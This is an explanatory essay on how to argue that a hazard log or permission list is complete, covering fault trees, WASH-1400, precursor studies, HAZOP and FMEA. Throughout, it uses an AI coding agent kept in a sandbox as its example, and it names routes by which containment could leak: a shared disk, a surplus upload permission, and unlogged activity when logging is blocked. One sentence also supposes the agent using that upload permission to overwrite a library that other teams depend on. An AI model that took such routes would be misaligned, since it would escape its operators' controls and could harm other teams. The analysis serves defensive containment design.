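# How to argue that a hazard or permission list built by discovery is complete enough

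## What a complete list would be, and why discovery alone cannot show it

A hazard log is a record of a system's identified hazards, their causes and their controls. A hazard here is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions, such as a level crossing with its barriers up while a train approaches. Engineers keep hazard logs for railways, chemical plants and warships, and add to them whenever an analysis, a test or an accident turns up something new. A permission list is a similar record in computer security. It lists the actions, resources or destinations that a program or agent may use. Permission lists also tend to grow by discovery, usually because a program needed something that nobody had listed. Someone eventually has to sign off the list, and they need to judge what is missing from it.

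In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) divided what he called the completeness question into two parts: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? Anyone can answer yes to the first part, but justifying that answer takes an argument. Ladkin held that HAZOP and FMEA, two of the most common hazard analysis methods, cannot supply one.

Official practice mostly requires less. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on the hazard log, uses a defence standard's definition of the log as a "continually updated record". Its companion procedure, ASEMS's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021), tells projects to combine several techniques so as to "maximise the proportion of hazards identified", and to justify their choice of techniques. It sets no figure for that proportion, and a project can follow the procedure in full without answering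 Ladkin's second part.

The same question arises for AI agents. For example, an AI coding agent is a language-model program that writes and runs code. Its operator keeps it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it can reach only a package server (to download software libraries), a name-resolution service (to turn host names into network addresses) and a logging service (to record what it does). Those destinations are its permission list. The operator applies default deny, the rule that the system refuses anything not on that list. The agent's containment list is broader and consists of the permissions, prohibitions and known escape routes that together define its boundary. The agent's demand profile is the probability distribution of the situations it meets in use. These might be bug fixes and library updates on most days, and occasionally a task that it cannot finish from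 inside the sandbox.

Even a permission list with three entries can be hard to check, mostly because the checker has to work out what each entry lets through and find anything the operator did not think of as a destination.

### Complete relative to what?

In functional hazard analysis, analysts go through a system's functions and ask what follows when each goes wrong. In January 2016 Squair, an engineer whose project was about to commit to a large campaign of this analysis, asked a system safety mailing list whether the method finds all the functional hazards "that we are, or should be, interested in" (*Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, 2016). The replies cover most of what can be said about the word "complete".

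Ladkin (2016) found it odd that people call completeness impossible, since hazard analysis teams spend much of their time discussing whether they have reached it. His advice was to fix an objective criterion of relative completeness, show that the list contains every hazard that falls under the criterion, and then ask what the criterion fails to cover. One way to get a criterion is to write down all the system's objects, their properties and the relations between them. The functional hazards are then the ones that this vocabulary can express, and with rigour and some luck an analyst can list them all. (He calls the method ontological hazard analysis.)

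He is describing internal completeness, which means that every hazard expressible in a stated model of the system is on the list. Suppose the model of the sandbox has four objects, the agent and the three services, and records only whether data can flow from one object to another. There are 4 × 3 = 12 directed flows. An analyst can decide whether each one is hazardous and prove by exhaustion that every hazardous flow in the model is on the list.

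But checking the twelve flows cannot reveal a thirteenth. If the sandbox shares a disk with another machine, or the package server passes requests on to the public internet, the model has no way to represent it. External completeness is the further property that the model itself leaves out nothing in the world that matters, and nobody can prove that in the same way. A proof about every hazard in the model can go through a written list, but there is no such list of everything in the world that matters. Writing one would produce a larger model, whose completeness would be open to the same doubt.

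Ladkin had made the same distinction in 2005, arguing that an engineer can sometimes prove that a formal design meets its requirements specification, but not that the specification is adequate. But proof can reduce how much is left unproven. When his group verified a mobile-phone protocol in the 1990s, they used a chain of proofs to link the finished algorithm to the description of a simple queue, so any remaining doubt about completeness concerned only the queue. Few systems reduce to anything so simple, and Ladkin conceded that other cases may not be so easy.

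Drew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University, accepted the distinction but doubted its value. Rae (2016) wrote that internal completeness is determinate if and only if the analyst can build a complete causal model for the properties of interest and keep it accurate. He treated whatever lies outside the bounds of the analysis, or is lost in the modelling, as a separate problem. He later argued that the more work goes into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world and the more likely it is that the safety problems lie outside it. The sandbox partly supports him. Its model has only twelve flows because it treats the package server as a single object, whereas a real server has caches, upstream mirrors and administrator accounts. Adding them would improve the model, but somebody would then have to keep a much longer list up to date.

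Neither Rae nor Ladkin presented data. Rae said in his first message that he had no strong evidence, only opinion and experience. He also demanded evidence that companies using Ladkin's technique build better systems, and Ladkin offered none. Ladkin replied that relative completeness matters to people who perform commercial hazard analyses, and that his method lets them demonstrate it to third parties such as assessors. This claim is narrower than the one Rae was attacking, and Rae's objection does not refute it. An assessor can check an enumeration against a model, which nobody can do with a list that came out of a meeting.

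However, evidence in Ladkin's own article supports Rae's view of where the danger lies. The article cites studies in which most unwelcome incidents with mission-critical systems involved inadequate requirements specifications. Its example is the airborne collision-avoidance system, where the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision exposed subtle inadequacies. If these findings are typical, most of the trouble starts in the requirements specification, where proof is not possible.

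Bennett (2016) took a more relaxed position in the same thread: completeness may be hard to prove mathematically, but engineers need only use their best efforts and up-to-date techniques, and a system will probably produce a new hazard anyway. This seems a fair account of an engineer's duty, but it gives the person who signs no way to say how much is missing.

### The errors a list can contain

Omissions differ a good deal in what they do and in whether anybody finds out. In the sandbox they might look like this:

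| Error | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | Nobody logged that the sandbox shares a disk with another machine | Nobody builds a control, and the danger remains |
| Missing permission | Some projects need a second package server | Default deny refuses the connection, the build fails, a developer complains |
| Surplus permission | The agent may upload to the package server, though it only needs to download | All work proceeds, and a route that nobody needed stays open |
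| Missing prohibition | No rule limits which names the agent may look up | All work proceeds, and nobody sees a failure |

A default-deny system can still lack a prohibition it needs, because it automatically refuses only what is not on the list. Once name resolution is on the list, the system allows any use of it that no explicit rule forbids. Some systems combine permissions and prohibitions by design. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* notes that Windows provides a "deny" right alongside its file permissions, so its administrators can omit either kind of entry.

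Hazard logs can also include too much. ASEMS warns that a team without enough operational and domain knowledge is likely to miss important hazards or include unrealistic ones, and that both errors are hard to correct late in a programme. Unrealistic entries use up attention and make a log look more thorough than it is.

The argument for default deny depends on which error is preferable. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle as "fail-safe defaults" in their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, and credited it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They wrote that "the default situation is lack of access" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Friday Star Wars*, 2005). Whoever forgets an entry then loses some work, and the loss leads to a correction. If the system instead allows whatever nobody has forbidden, each forgotten entry leaves open access that should have been blocked.

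Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out that this reasoning assumes denied access is a safe state. That is often true, but if the operator forgets to put the logging service on the list, default deny refuses the connection. Unless someone has arranged for the agent to halt when logging fails, the agent carries on with nobody recording what it does, so the missing permission has removed a control. Whether an omission fails safe therefore has to be checked for each entry, which requires some idea of what the entry was for.

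The table also suggests why discovery improves a list unevenly. Missing permissions generate complaints, so a list that grows through complaints will include more and more of what the agent needs. Surplus permissions and missing prohibitions don't generate complaints. After a year of corrections, the operator may have a permission list with no known gaps but several entries that are far too broad, and those corrections will feel like evidence that the list is good.

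### Why a falling rate of new finds is ambiguous

A team that logged thirty hazards in its first month and one in its sixth may be nearly done, but it may also have many hazards left to find. The expected number of new finds in a month is the sum, over all entries not yet on the list, of the chance that the month's search finds each one. That number is one if two entries are missing and each has a one-in-two chance of being found, and it is also one if a hundred are missing and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance.

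The chances also depend on the search. A team that keeps using the same checklist will soon find everything it can reveal, and the team's rate of new finds will drop to zero however many items remain undiscovered. When the finds come from use, the chances depend on the demand profile. The sandbox's operator learns very little from six months of bug fixes about what the agent will try to reach when someone asks it to move a database. Statistical methods can estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet on the list, but they too assume that the next observation arises in the same way as the earlier ones.

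Changing the method often exposes gaps in a list. Ladkin recounted that Daniel Jackson, using formal analysis, found that an example in a book by Nancy Leveson did not give a complete hazard analysis. Jan Sanders then applied ontological hazard analysis to the same example and found features that Jackson's analysis had missed. This is one textbook example, told by an advocate of ontological hazard analysis, so it is weak evidence about which method is best, but it shows that a skilled analyst finished with more still to find. The general point is accepted in risk theory. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) acknowledges that different methods can produce different sets of risk scenarios for the same problem.

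The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, considered an impossibly large number of accident sequences and selected a relatively small number that it judged significant for the risk of a core melt. A review group for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked whether the study had found all the significant ones. According to Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, nobody had since shown any new sequence to be important, in the sense of doubling or tripling the estimated risk. The group could not agree on what the lack of important new sequences meant. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences could add at most a small multiple to the risk, because forerunners of unlisted major accidents might have begun to appear in the several hundred reactor-years of experience by then. Others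 had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The group added that if forerunners had appeared, nobody had yet recognized them, with the possible exception of the events at the Browns Ferry plant.

A record with no new entries can mean that nothing happened, or that something happened and nobody recognized it. A team can't tell which from the record alone. It also needs to know where it searched, what methods it used, and whether a new method or group of people still finds anything.

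### Three claims inside one word

Lewis and colleagues also complained that discussions of completeness easily slide into the superficial answer that all such analyses are incomplete by definition. That answer is true but unhelpful, because "complete" can mean at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

Inside a model, an analyst can sometimes prove that nothing is missing from a list. Outside a model, the analyst can make this true by definition. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe risk as a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. When a critic says he worries only about the scenarios nobody thought of, they add category N+1, called "other", which contains everything not in the first N. This makes the list logically complete, though they admit that it looks at first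 like a logical trick. The new category is useful because it replaces an unanswerable complaint with the question of what probability "other" should have. Some evidence always bears on that question, including the fact that no "other" scenario has occurred yet, since any that had would already be listed separately.

Default deny gives a permission list an "other" category too, and a better one, because the system refuses whatever falls into it. A hazard log has no equivalent way to block a hazard it doesn't list.

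*Few entries are missing.* This is a claim about a count, and it can be true of a dangerous list. Suppose the sandbox's hazard log lacks forty entries, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of costing an hour's work. The expected loss is 0.04 hours a year. Now suppose it lacks a single entry, with the same yearly chance of costing ten thousand hours. The expected loss is ten hours, from a log with one gap. (Kaplan and Garrick would object to the multiplication, since it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equivalent when their products match. Their objection makes the count look even less informative.)

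Lewis and colleagues thought the claim worth defending was that one can show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted" from the overall risk. They considered mathematical completeness conceptually impossible for the fault trees and event trees of WASH-1400, the diagrams that trace how failures combine into accidents. They defined "significant" as a factor of two or more in overall risk, and a threshold like that makes the claim possible to refute.

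It is also the hardest of the three to support, because the analyst has to bound the danger from things nobody has described. The WASH-1400 team could estimate the combined contribution of the sequences it had dropped as improbable, because it had already identified them. It asserted that the sum was small, and the reviewers had no reason to doubt this, though they had not verified it. They were unconvinced that some classes of event the study had set aside, including fires and earthquakes, were negligible. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could give such high confidence about the summed probability of known and unknown sequences in a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

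The operator of the sandbox can correctly make the first claim about the twelve flows. To make the third, the operator must judge how often the agent will meet situations where an unlisted route matters, and how bad the result would be. Both depend on the demand profile, so a claim that held while the agent fixed bugs will need a new argument when the agent is given a different job.

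## Deriving the list from a top event: fault trees and master logic diagrams

An analyst can start from the harm and work backwards to its possible causes instead of waiting for hazards to turn up. The usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram that breaks one unwanted event, called the top event, into combinations of simpler failures. The nuclear industry has relied on fault trees for about fifty years, and its regulators and critics have argued for most of that time about what the trees leave out. The industry is therefore a good case for judging how well the method supports a claim of completeness.

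### From the top event to the cut sets

The analyst first has to state the top event precisely enough to identify its causes, for example "traffic from the agent reaches a host that is not on the permission list" rather than "the sandbox is insecure". The next step is to list the event's immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. "Immediate" means only one step back, because an analyst who jumps straight to root causes tends to skip some. "Necessary and sufficient" means that the listed causes are enough to produce the event and that it cannot happen without them. The analyst joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all are required. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching basic events, which are failures that don't need to be broken down further or can't be for lack of data.

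Lunt, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, uses a fire protection system as an example. The top event is that the system fails to respond to a fire. This happens if the detectors miss the fire or the water deluge fails to activate. The deluge fails if the pump does not start or something blocks the nozzles. If heat and smoke detectors back each other up, detection fails only when both miss the fire, so that gate is an AND. Writing + for OR and · for AND:

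top event = (heat · smoke) + pump + nozzles

A cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The fire protection system has three minimal cut sets: {pump}, {nozzles} and {heat, smoke}. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* treats finding minimal cut sets as the qualitative half of the analysis, which comes before any probabilities. For a large plant, the expansion is too long to do by hand, so analysts use software such as SAPHIRE, from Idaho National Laboratory.

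If the causes listed under every gate of a fault tree are exhaustive, the cut sets for the top event are exhaustive too, so an assessor can check the tree one gate at a time. But a cause missing from a single gate is enough to break the argument, and checking the other gates will not reveal it.

### One missing route

Suppose the operator of the sandbox draws a tree with three routes to an unapproved host, one through each approved service. Two things must go wrong on each route: the service relays traffic that it should not, and the firewall rule behind it fails to block that traffic. The operator gives each of these six failures a probability of 0.01 over a year and assumes that they are independent. Each route then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. When the probabilities are this small, the chance of the top event is very close to the sum over the cut sets:

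3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003

The tree omits a fourth route, which runs through the shared disk to a machine with open internet access. A single setting stops traffic from leaving that way, and it has a 0.001 chance of failing. The true total is therefore 0.0003 + 0.001 = 0.0013, more than four times the computed one. Although the setting is ten times more reliable than any part in the tree, the missing route accounts for 77% of the true total because nothing backs the setting up.

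The omission also misdirects effort. If the operator halves all six failure probabilities, the computed total falls by 75%, to 0.000075, but the true total falls by only 17%, from 0.0013 to about 0.0011. Good defences make this problem worse, because an omitted route can more easily exceed a smaller known total.

### Failures with a shared cause

The computed total can also be wrong when every route is in the tree. Suppose the operator generates a service's settings and its firewall rule from the same configuration template. A mistake in the template then defeats both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and one simple way to model it is to assume that a fixed fraction of each part's failure probability comes from causes that take out both parts. With a fraction of 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and each independent part is 0.009. The probability that both fail is

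0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the original 0.0001. If each route has its own template, the total for the three routes rises to about 0.0032. If one template covers all three, a single mistake opens them all, and the total is about 0.0012. The individual failure probabilities are the same in every case, so the operator cannot tell which applies without finding out where the settings come from.

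Shared causes also remove the warnings that would otherwise precede an accident. In their 1978 review of WASH-1400, Lewis and colleagues imagined an accident that requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The accident has a one-in-a-million chance, but the first two events will coincide about a hundred times for every accident, which gives the operators many opportunities to learn. If a common cause produces all three events at once, the accident may happen without any earlier warning.

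The WASH-1400 team had tried to bound common causes, but only on the event trees it had kept because they had an appreciable probability under normal analysis. (An event tree starts from an initial upset and branches forward according to whether each safety system works.) The review group objected that a common cause could make a discarded tree probable enough to matter. The group agreed that a common cause can melt the core only through some event tree, but because the study had discarded some trees, a defender could not conclude from this that inventing new "what ifs" adds nothing.

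The group's remedy was to defend against the initiating events themselves, which it considered mostly known and countable. It listed eight kinds: fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and missiles, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and tsunamis, and tornadoes and hurricanes. This is sensible engineering advice, but it is weaker as an argument for completeness, because "human error" can cover almost anything and the analyst still has to work out which errors matter.

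### Master logic diagrams

In nuclear risk assessment, an event tree starts from an initiating event, a disturbance that challenges the plant's control and safety systems. Analysts can derive these events with a master logic diagram, which applies the logic of a fault tree to the whole plant. The analyst starts with a top event such as "radioactive material escapes from the plant" and works down to categories of initiating event. The diagram usually doesn't include probabilities.

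For a water-cooled reactor, the first split might be between material from the core and material from anywhere else, such as stored spent fuel. Core material escapes only if the fuel is damaged and the barriers around it fail. One cause of fuel damage is overheating, which happens when the reactor produces too much heat or the coolant removes too little. The coolant removes too little if it has leaked away, or if it is present but cannot carry the heat off. These headings cover familiar initiating events, including pipe breaks, relief valves that stick open, and loss of the feedwater supply.

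The upper levels of such a diagram make a much better case for completeness than a brainstorm does, because their divisions cover every possibility. Material comes either from the core or from somewhere else, and the split between too much heat produced and too little removed follows from conservation of energy. At lower levels, the analyst runs out of such divisions and has to rely on knowing the plant, so a pipe missing from the drawings will also be missing from the diagram.

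The operator of the sandbox could have used the same method. Traffic reaches an unapproved host either through a listed service or by some other path. Drawing a branch for each includes the shared disk under "some other path" before anyone knows about it, much as Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" would. With that branch drawn, the operator can't forget to look for other paths and assign them a probability, but still has to do both.

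Regulators did not always work this way, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). In the late 1940s, Edward Teller's reactor safeguards committee asked each planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. The committee then tried to imagine a worse one, and if it succeeded, it judged the analysis inadequate. Clifford Beck, of the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, conceded in 1959 that under this approach it was "never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined". From 1966 the regulators published lists of accidents for applicants to analyse.

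The 2026 guide tells applicants to put such lists aside and begin with a "blank sheet of paper". Its best reason is that people given a ready-made list tend to check which of its events apply to their plant and forget to look for missing ones. The guide also calls for a team of at least three people with wide-ranging expertise, and for a search that covers every radioactive source and every operating state, including shutdowns for refuelling. These are good ways to find more events, but none of them proves that the search has found everything. The guide asks only for assurance that the resulting set is "sufficient".

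### Exclusions that analysts know about, and others

Analysts also leave things out on purpose. They use a screening criterion to drop a hazard before modelling it, either because it cannot occur at the site (a tsunami far inland) or because a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its contribution is still small. They also set a truncation limit, a probability below which the software discards cut sets, because a large model has too many to keep. They usually check this limit by lowering it in steps until the total barely changes.

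Suppose the operator's tree also has fifty cut sets with three failures each, every failure having a probability of 0.01. Each cut set has a probability of 0.000001, so a limit of 0.00001 discards them all. Together they would have added 0.00005 to a total of 0.0003, so leaving them out is perhaps tolerable. But if the three failures in just one of them share a configuration error, with the same common-cause fraction of 0.1, that cut set's real probability is about 0.001, and the software has discarded the largest contribution in the model. Analysts therefore need to include common causes in the model before they truncate, for the same reason that the Lewis group worried about discarded event trees.

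In the NRC's current guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this remaining doubt completeness uncertainty, the uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of study that WASH-1400 pioneered.) They divide these contributors into those the analysts know about but did not include and those nobody knows about.

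A plant may have no earthquake model, for example, or its analysts may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. The analysts can then extend the model, or do a bounding analysis to show that the missing part could have little effect on the result. The operator of the sandbox might know that the tree omits theft of the machine, and argue that the chance of theft is at most 0.00001 a year. Leaving it out then changes the total by no more than about 3%.

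A bounding analysis can only cover contributors that someone has identified. For unknown ones, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, and also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action. If the operator can tolerate a probability of 0.01 and has computed 0.0003, the unknown routes could together be about thirty times as likely as all the routes in the tree before the total exceeded the limit. This margin is a real protection, but the operator cannot tell from the tree whether it is large enough.

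The division is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because a known contributor can still be impossible to bound. The guidance mentions ageing and organisational factors as things that risk assessments typically omit. People in the industry know that equipment ages and that badly run organisations have more accidents. But according to the guidance, there is no agreement on how to model some effects of this kind, and analysts must accept gaps where no method exists.

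### WASH-1400 against experience

The margin a plant needs depends partly on how wrong earlier analyses were. Lewis and colleagues judged the fault-tree and event-tree method sound, and called WASH-1400 the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. They could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow.

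One reason was that the team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, but many of the others had no such device. The group was also "unconvinced by the arguments for completeness" on common-cause failures. The NRC later withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary.

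The group's best evidence about common causes was the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, the most serious accident at a US commercial reactor of its type up to then. Human error started the fire, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The plant had violated cable separation rules meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling both a system and its backup. After five and a half hours, the staff had lost control of all eleven relief valves and could not keep the pressure low. Their only source of water was a pump meant for the control rods, and it was too small for the long term. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

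WASH-1400 came out seven months later with an appendix on the fire, which put the chance of a core melt, once the fire had started, at about one in 300. The review group did not trust the calculation. It treated the failure of the last four valves as a random event with an average time of five and a half hours, which implies a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. In fact the four valves shared an air supply, and heavy use had emptied it. (By the same reasoning, the group pointed out, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.)

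The group concluded that WASH-1400 had not predicted the fire, since fire does not emerge from the study as an important way for accidents to begin. The analysts knew that fires happen and had a recent one to write about, but they missed fire's importance, which came from damage to several systems at once.

The group also recommended that the NRC use the methods of WASH-1400 to analyse real events as they occurred. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) gave the programme's first results, covering about 19,400 event reports that US plants had filed between 1969 and 1979. Minarick and Kukielka looked for failures of a safety function, degradation of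 more than one function, and unusual initiating events. They picked out 529 reports for detailed review and found 169 precursors, meaning events that could form part of a chain leading to severe core damage. They rated 52 of these as significant.

For each precursor they drew one event tree for what had happened and another for what might have followed, and estimated the chance of severe core damage given that the precursor had occurred. The frequency is essentially the sum of these chances divided by the years of reactor operation. They estimated 0.0017 to 0.0045 per reactor-year, or roughly one severe accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. WASH-1400 had put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. Severe core damage is broader than core melt, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap of 34 to 90 times is hard to explain by definitions alone.

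The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, replied in September 1982 with a review arguing that the new estimate was too high. The Electric Power Research Institute, another industry body, had already defended the older WASH-1400 figures against the Lewis group. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that those figures were too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and were most likely quite pessimistic. If this holds for core melts, the true frequency was at most about one in 5,000, and even the lower end of the precursor estimate is more than eight times too high.

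The precursor study contains good reasons to doubt its estimate. Three Mile Island accounts for about half of it, and a single accident is weak evidence for a rate. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, asked in the preface whether anyone could tell if the frequency of such accidents in early 1979 was once every four years or once every hundred. He reported that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even a hundred. The NRC accepted that reviewers had raised substantive questions about the absolute frequencies, and considered identifying important sequences the most reliable use of the programme.

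Even without Three Mile Island, the estimate is at least seventeen times the WASH-1400 figure, so the objection about that accident has limited force. A later Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, found a lower average frequency for 1980 and 1981. That does not vindicate the industry either, because plants had changed their equipment and procedures after the accident, and the lower frequency could reflect those changes rather than a correction to the earlier estimate.

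Sequences missing from WASH-1400 may not explain the whole gap, which could also come from wrong numbers or from an overestimate in the precursor study. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their figures for individual initiating events and safety functions agreed with WASH-1400 only to within a factor of ten. Estimating the frequency of an accident sequence means multiplying several such figures, so two tenfold errors in the same direction produce a hundredfold error. These data are not enough to tell the three explanations apart.

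The individual events are more informative than the total. The three largest contributors were Three Mile Island, the loss of some of the instrumentation at the Rancho Seco plant, and the Browns Ferry fire. WASH-1400 had underrated fire. For Three Mile Island, the list was good enough, but the people who had it did not act on it. The accident began with a loss of feedwater and a relief valve that stuck open, and WASH-1400 had named upsets of this general kind, along with small losses of coolant and human error, as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, the Lewis group complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

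### The event at the top

A careful fault tree can support the fairly strong claim that the analysts have found all the minimal cut sets for a given top event in a given model of the system. The evidence is the gate-by-gate check and a bound on everything the analysts knowingly left out.

But the claim covers only the chosen top event. Suppose the agent in the sandbox uses its unneeded upload permission to overwrite a software library that other teams depend on. No traffic has reached an unapproved host, so the overwrite would not appear in the tree even if the operator had found every route, including the shared disk. Adding detail would not help, because the tree covers only ways traffic can get out.

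The choice of top event also matters in nuclear work. Lewis and colleagues credited WASH-1400 as the first study to systematically calculate the consequences of a large release other than early deaths, such as delayed cancers and contaminated land. An analyst who considered only early deaths could have drawn a fault tree without errors and still missed most of the people an accident would harm.

Top events therefore have to come from somewhere else. In a 2019 letter that the NRC quotes in its 2026 guide, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards suggested that designers of new reactors ask "how could I make this system fail". The committee also pointed them to HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could deviate from what its designers intended.

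## Deriving the list from the system's parts: HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and ontological analysis

The fault tree for the sandbox omitted the agent overwriting a shared library because nobody had chosen that as a top event. Analysts don't have to choose a top event if they start from the parts of the system. They list the parts, ask the same few questions about each, and write down every answer. Depending on the method, a part can be a flow, a component, a command, a word in a formal description, or a resource that two programs share. The result is usually a table, which an assessor can check for empty cells.

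### Flows and guide words

Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, in the 1960s to check designs for new plants. A team of about six works through the piping diagram one line at a time. For each line, the team picks out the properties that matter, such as pressure, temperature and flow rate, and uses a fixed set of guide words to suggest how each could depart from the design. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, gives the standard guide words as no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, and reverse. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. If a deviation has a plausible cause and a hazardous effect, the team considers how to change the design.

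In the sandbox, data takes the place of chemicals. One row of the HAZOP might read:

| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library from package server to agent | Reverse | Agent sends a library to the server | Permission covers uploads as well as downloads | Other teams install an altered library | Restrict the permission to downloads |

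The fault tree left out this hazard. Nobody on the team had to think of it beforehand, because the team considers "reverse" for every flow, and the reverse of a download is an upload.

The sandbox model has twelve flows, so seven guide words produce 84 questions even if each flow has only one property worth considering. A team that answers all of them can claim to have applied every guide word to every flow in the diagram, but it also needs to record the deviations it dismissed. Some HAZOP teams used to write down only the hazardous deviations, so a reader couldn't tell whether they had dismissed a deviation or never discussed it. According to Pumfrey, most studies now record every deviation, with a reason for each one the team accepts.

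Pumfrey adapted HAZOP for software as SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Its guide words describe what can go wrong with data: omission, commission (data arrives when none should), early, late, and wrong value. In one trial, a team applied an early version to an aircraft subsystem that already had a complete hazard analysis. The team covered seven flows in two days and, for those flows, found every safety-related failure in the earlier analysis. It also confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. Some of the team had worked on the earlier analysis, so the matching results are weak evidence. The extra hazard is more interesting because it came from a small part of a system whose analysis was thought to be complete.

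The trial also changed the method. The team started with a long table of tightly defined guide words, but kept having to revise it and then recheck finished pages against the new words. The team concluded that guide words work best as discussion starters. This is probably right, but it means a finished HAZOP supports a weaker claim. A completed row then shows that people discussed "late" for a certain flow, but they may have missed some of the ways it could be late. Pumfrey accepted this, writing that the deviations a SHARD analysis considers "will almost certainly exclude some which are possible", and that only an imaginary observer with complete knowledge of the system could list them all.

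### A vocabulary refined in steps

A HAZOP team also has to choose a diagram before it can apply guide words. Ladkin points out that this choice takes skill and experience, which is one reason he thinks HAZOP cannot by itself establish whether a hazard list is complete. His ontological analysis keeps the guide words but changes what the analyst applies them to.

The analyst begins with a description of the system simple enough that a reader can see whether it is right. The analyst lists the system's objects, properties and relations, and applies HAZOP to that vocabulary. The analyst then adds a little detail, proves that the new description is faithful to the old one, and repeats the analysis on the larger vocabulary. Each step adds only a few words, so the analyst can see which hazards each new word makes it possible to express.

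For the sandbox, the simplest description might have an agent, an outside world and the relation "sends to". The rule is that the agent sends nothing outside except to approved hosts. The next description adds the three services. To prove that the rule still holds, the analyst has to show that every path out of the sandbox runs through one of the services and that each service forwards data only to approved hosts. The proof will succeed because the description includes no shared disk. But the analyst has to write down the assumption that no other path exists, and someone can then check it against the real machine.

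Ladkin thinks that stating such proof obligations matters more than discharging them. This reduces the work, but the method still takes a lot of effort. He says he needed a year and some help to learn the formal language he used, and the proofs for his group's mobile-phone protocol ran to about a hundred pages. Analysts may use FMEA or fault trees in place of HAZOP at each step. The result is a claim of internal completeness, the strongest available from any of these methods, though it still depends on the analyst finding every hazard that the vocabulary can express.

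### Routes that nobody intended

HAZOP teams study the flows that designers intended, but the operator of a sandbox also needs to find unintended ones. In 1983 Richard Kemmerer, a computer scientist, published the shared resource matrix, a method for finding ways that information can pass between programs that should be isolated from each other.

One side of the matrix lists the attributes of every resource the programs share, such as the contents of a file. The other side lists every operation the programs can perform. The analyst marks each cell to show whether the operation can read the attribute, change it, both or neither. An operation that reads a value derived from an attribute counts as reading the attribute. If a confined program can change an attribute that an outside program can read, the analyst has found a possible route and has to close it or record why it is harmless.

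A row for the shared disk would show that the agent can change its contents and that another machine can read them. The analyst doesn't have to imagine why anyone would use the disk to pass information. The method therefore suits containment lists, where the dangerous route may have looked irrelevant to the designers. A finished matrix shows that the analyst has compared every listed operation with every listed attribute. The list of operations is usually easier to check than the list of attributes, because software interfaces tend to be documented, while resources can be shared by accident.

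Electrical engineers have a related method called sneak circuit analysis. It originated with an accident in which a Mercury-Redstone rocket's plugs disconnected at launch in an order that briefly completed a circuit through the abort system, and the rocket came back down on its launch pad. Boeing engineers developed a way to redraw circuits so that unintended current paths become obvious, and others extended it to any source from which something harmful might reach a target. Pumfrey describes the extended version as a HAZOP combined with a systematic search for unintended flows. He also complains that commercial restrictions have kept most of the details out of print.

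### Components that fail and commands that go wrong

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each component, the known ways it can fail, and the effects of each failure. For the sandbox, the analyst might record that the logging service can stop, lose records or write them late. A finished FMEA supports the claim that the analyst has considered every known failure mode of every listed component. Pumfrey recommends FMEA mainly for confirming that a design meets safety requirements set earlier. The name also covers many different practices, and he cites a bibliography with around fifty procedures or standards for it. An assessor who sees only "FMEA" in a hazard log therefore still has to ask what the analysts did.

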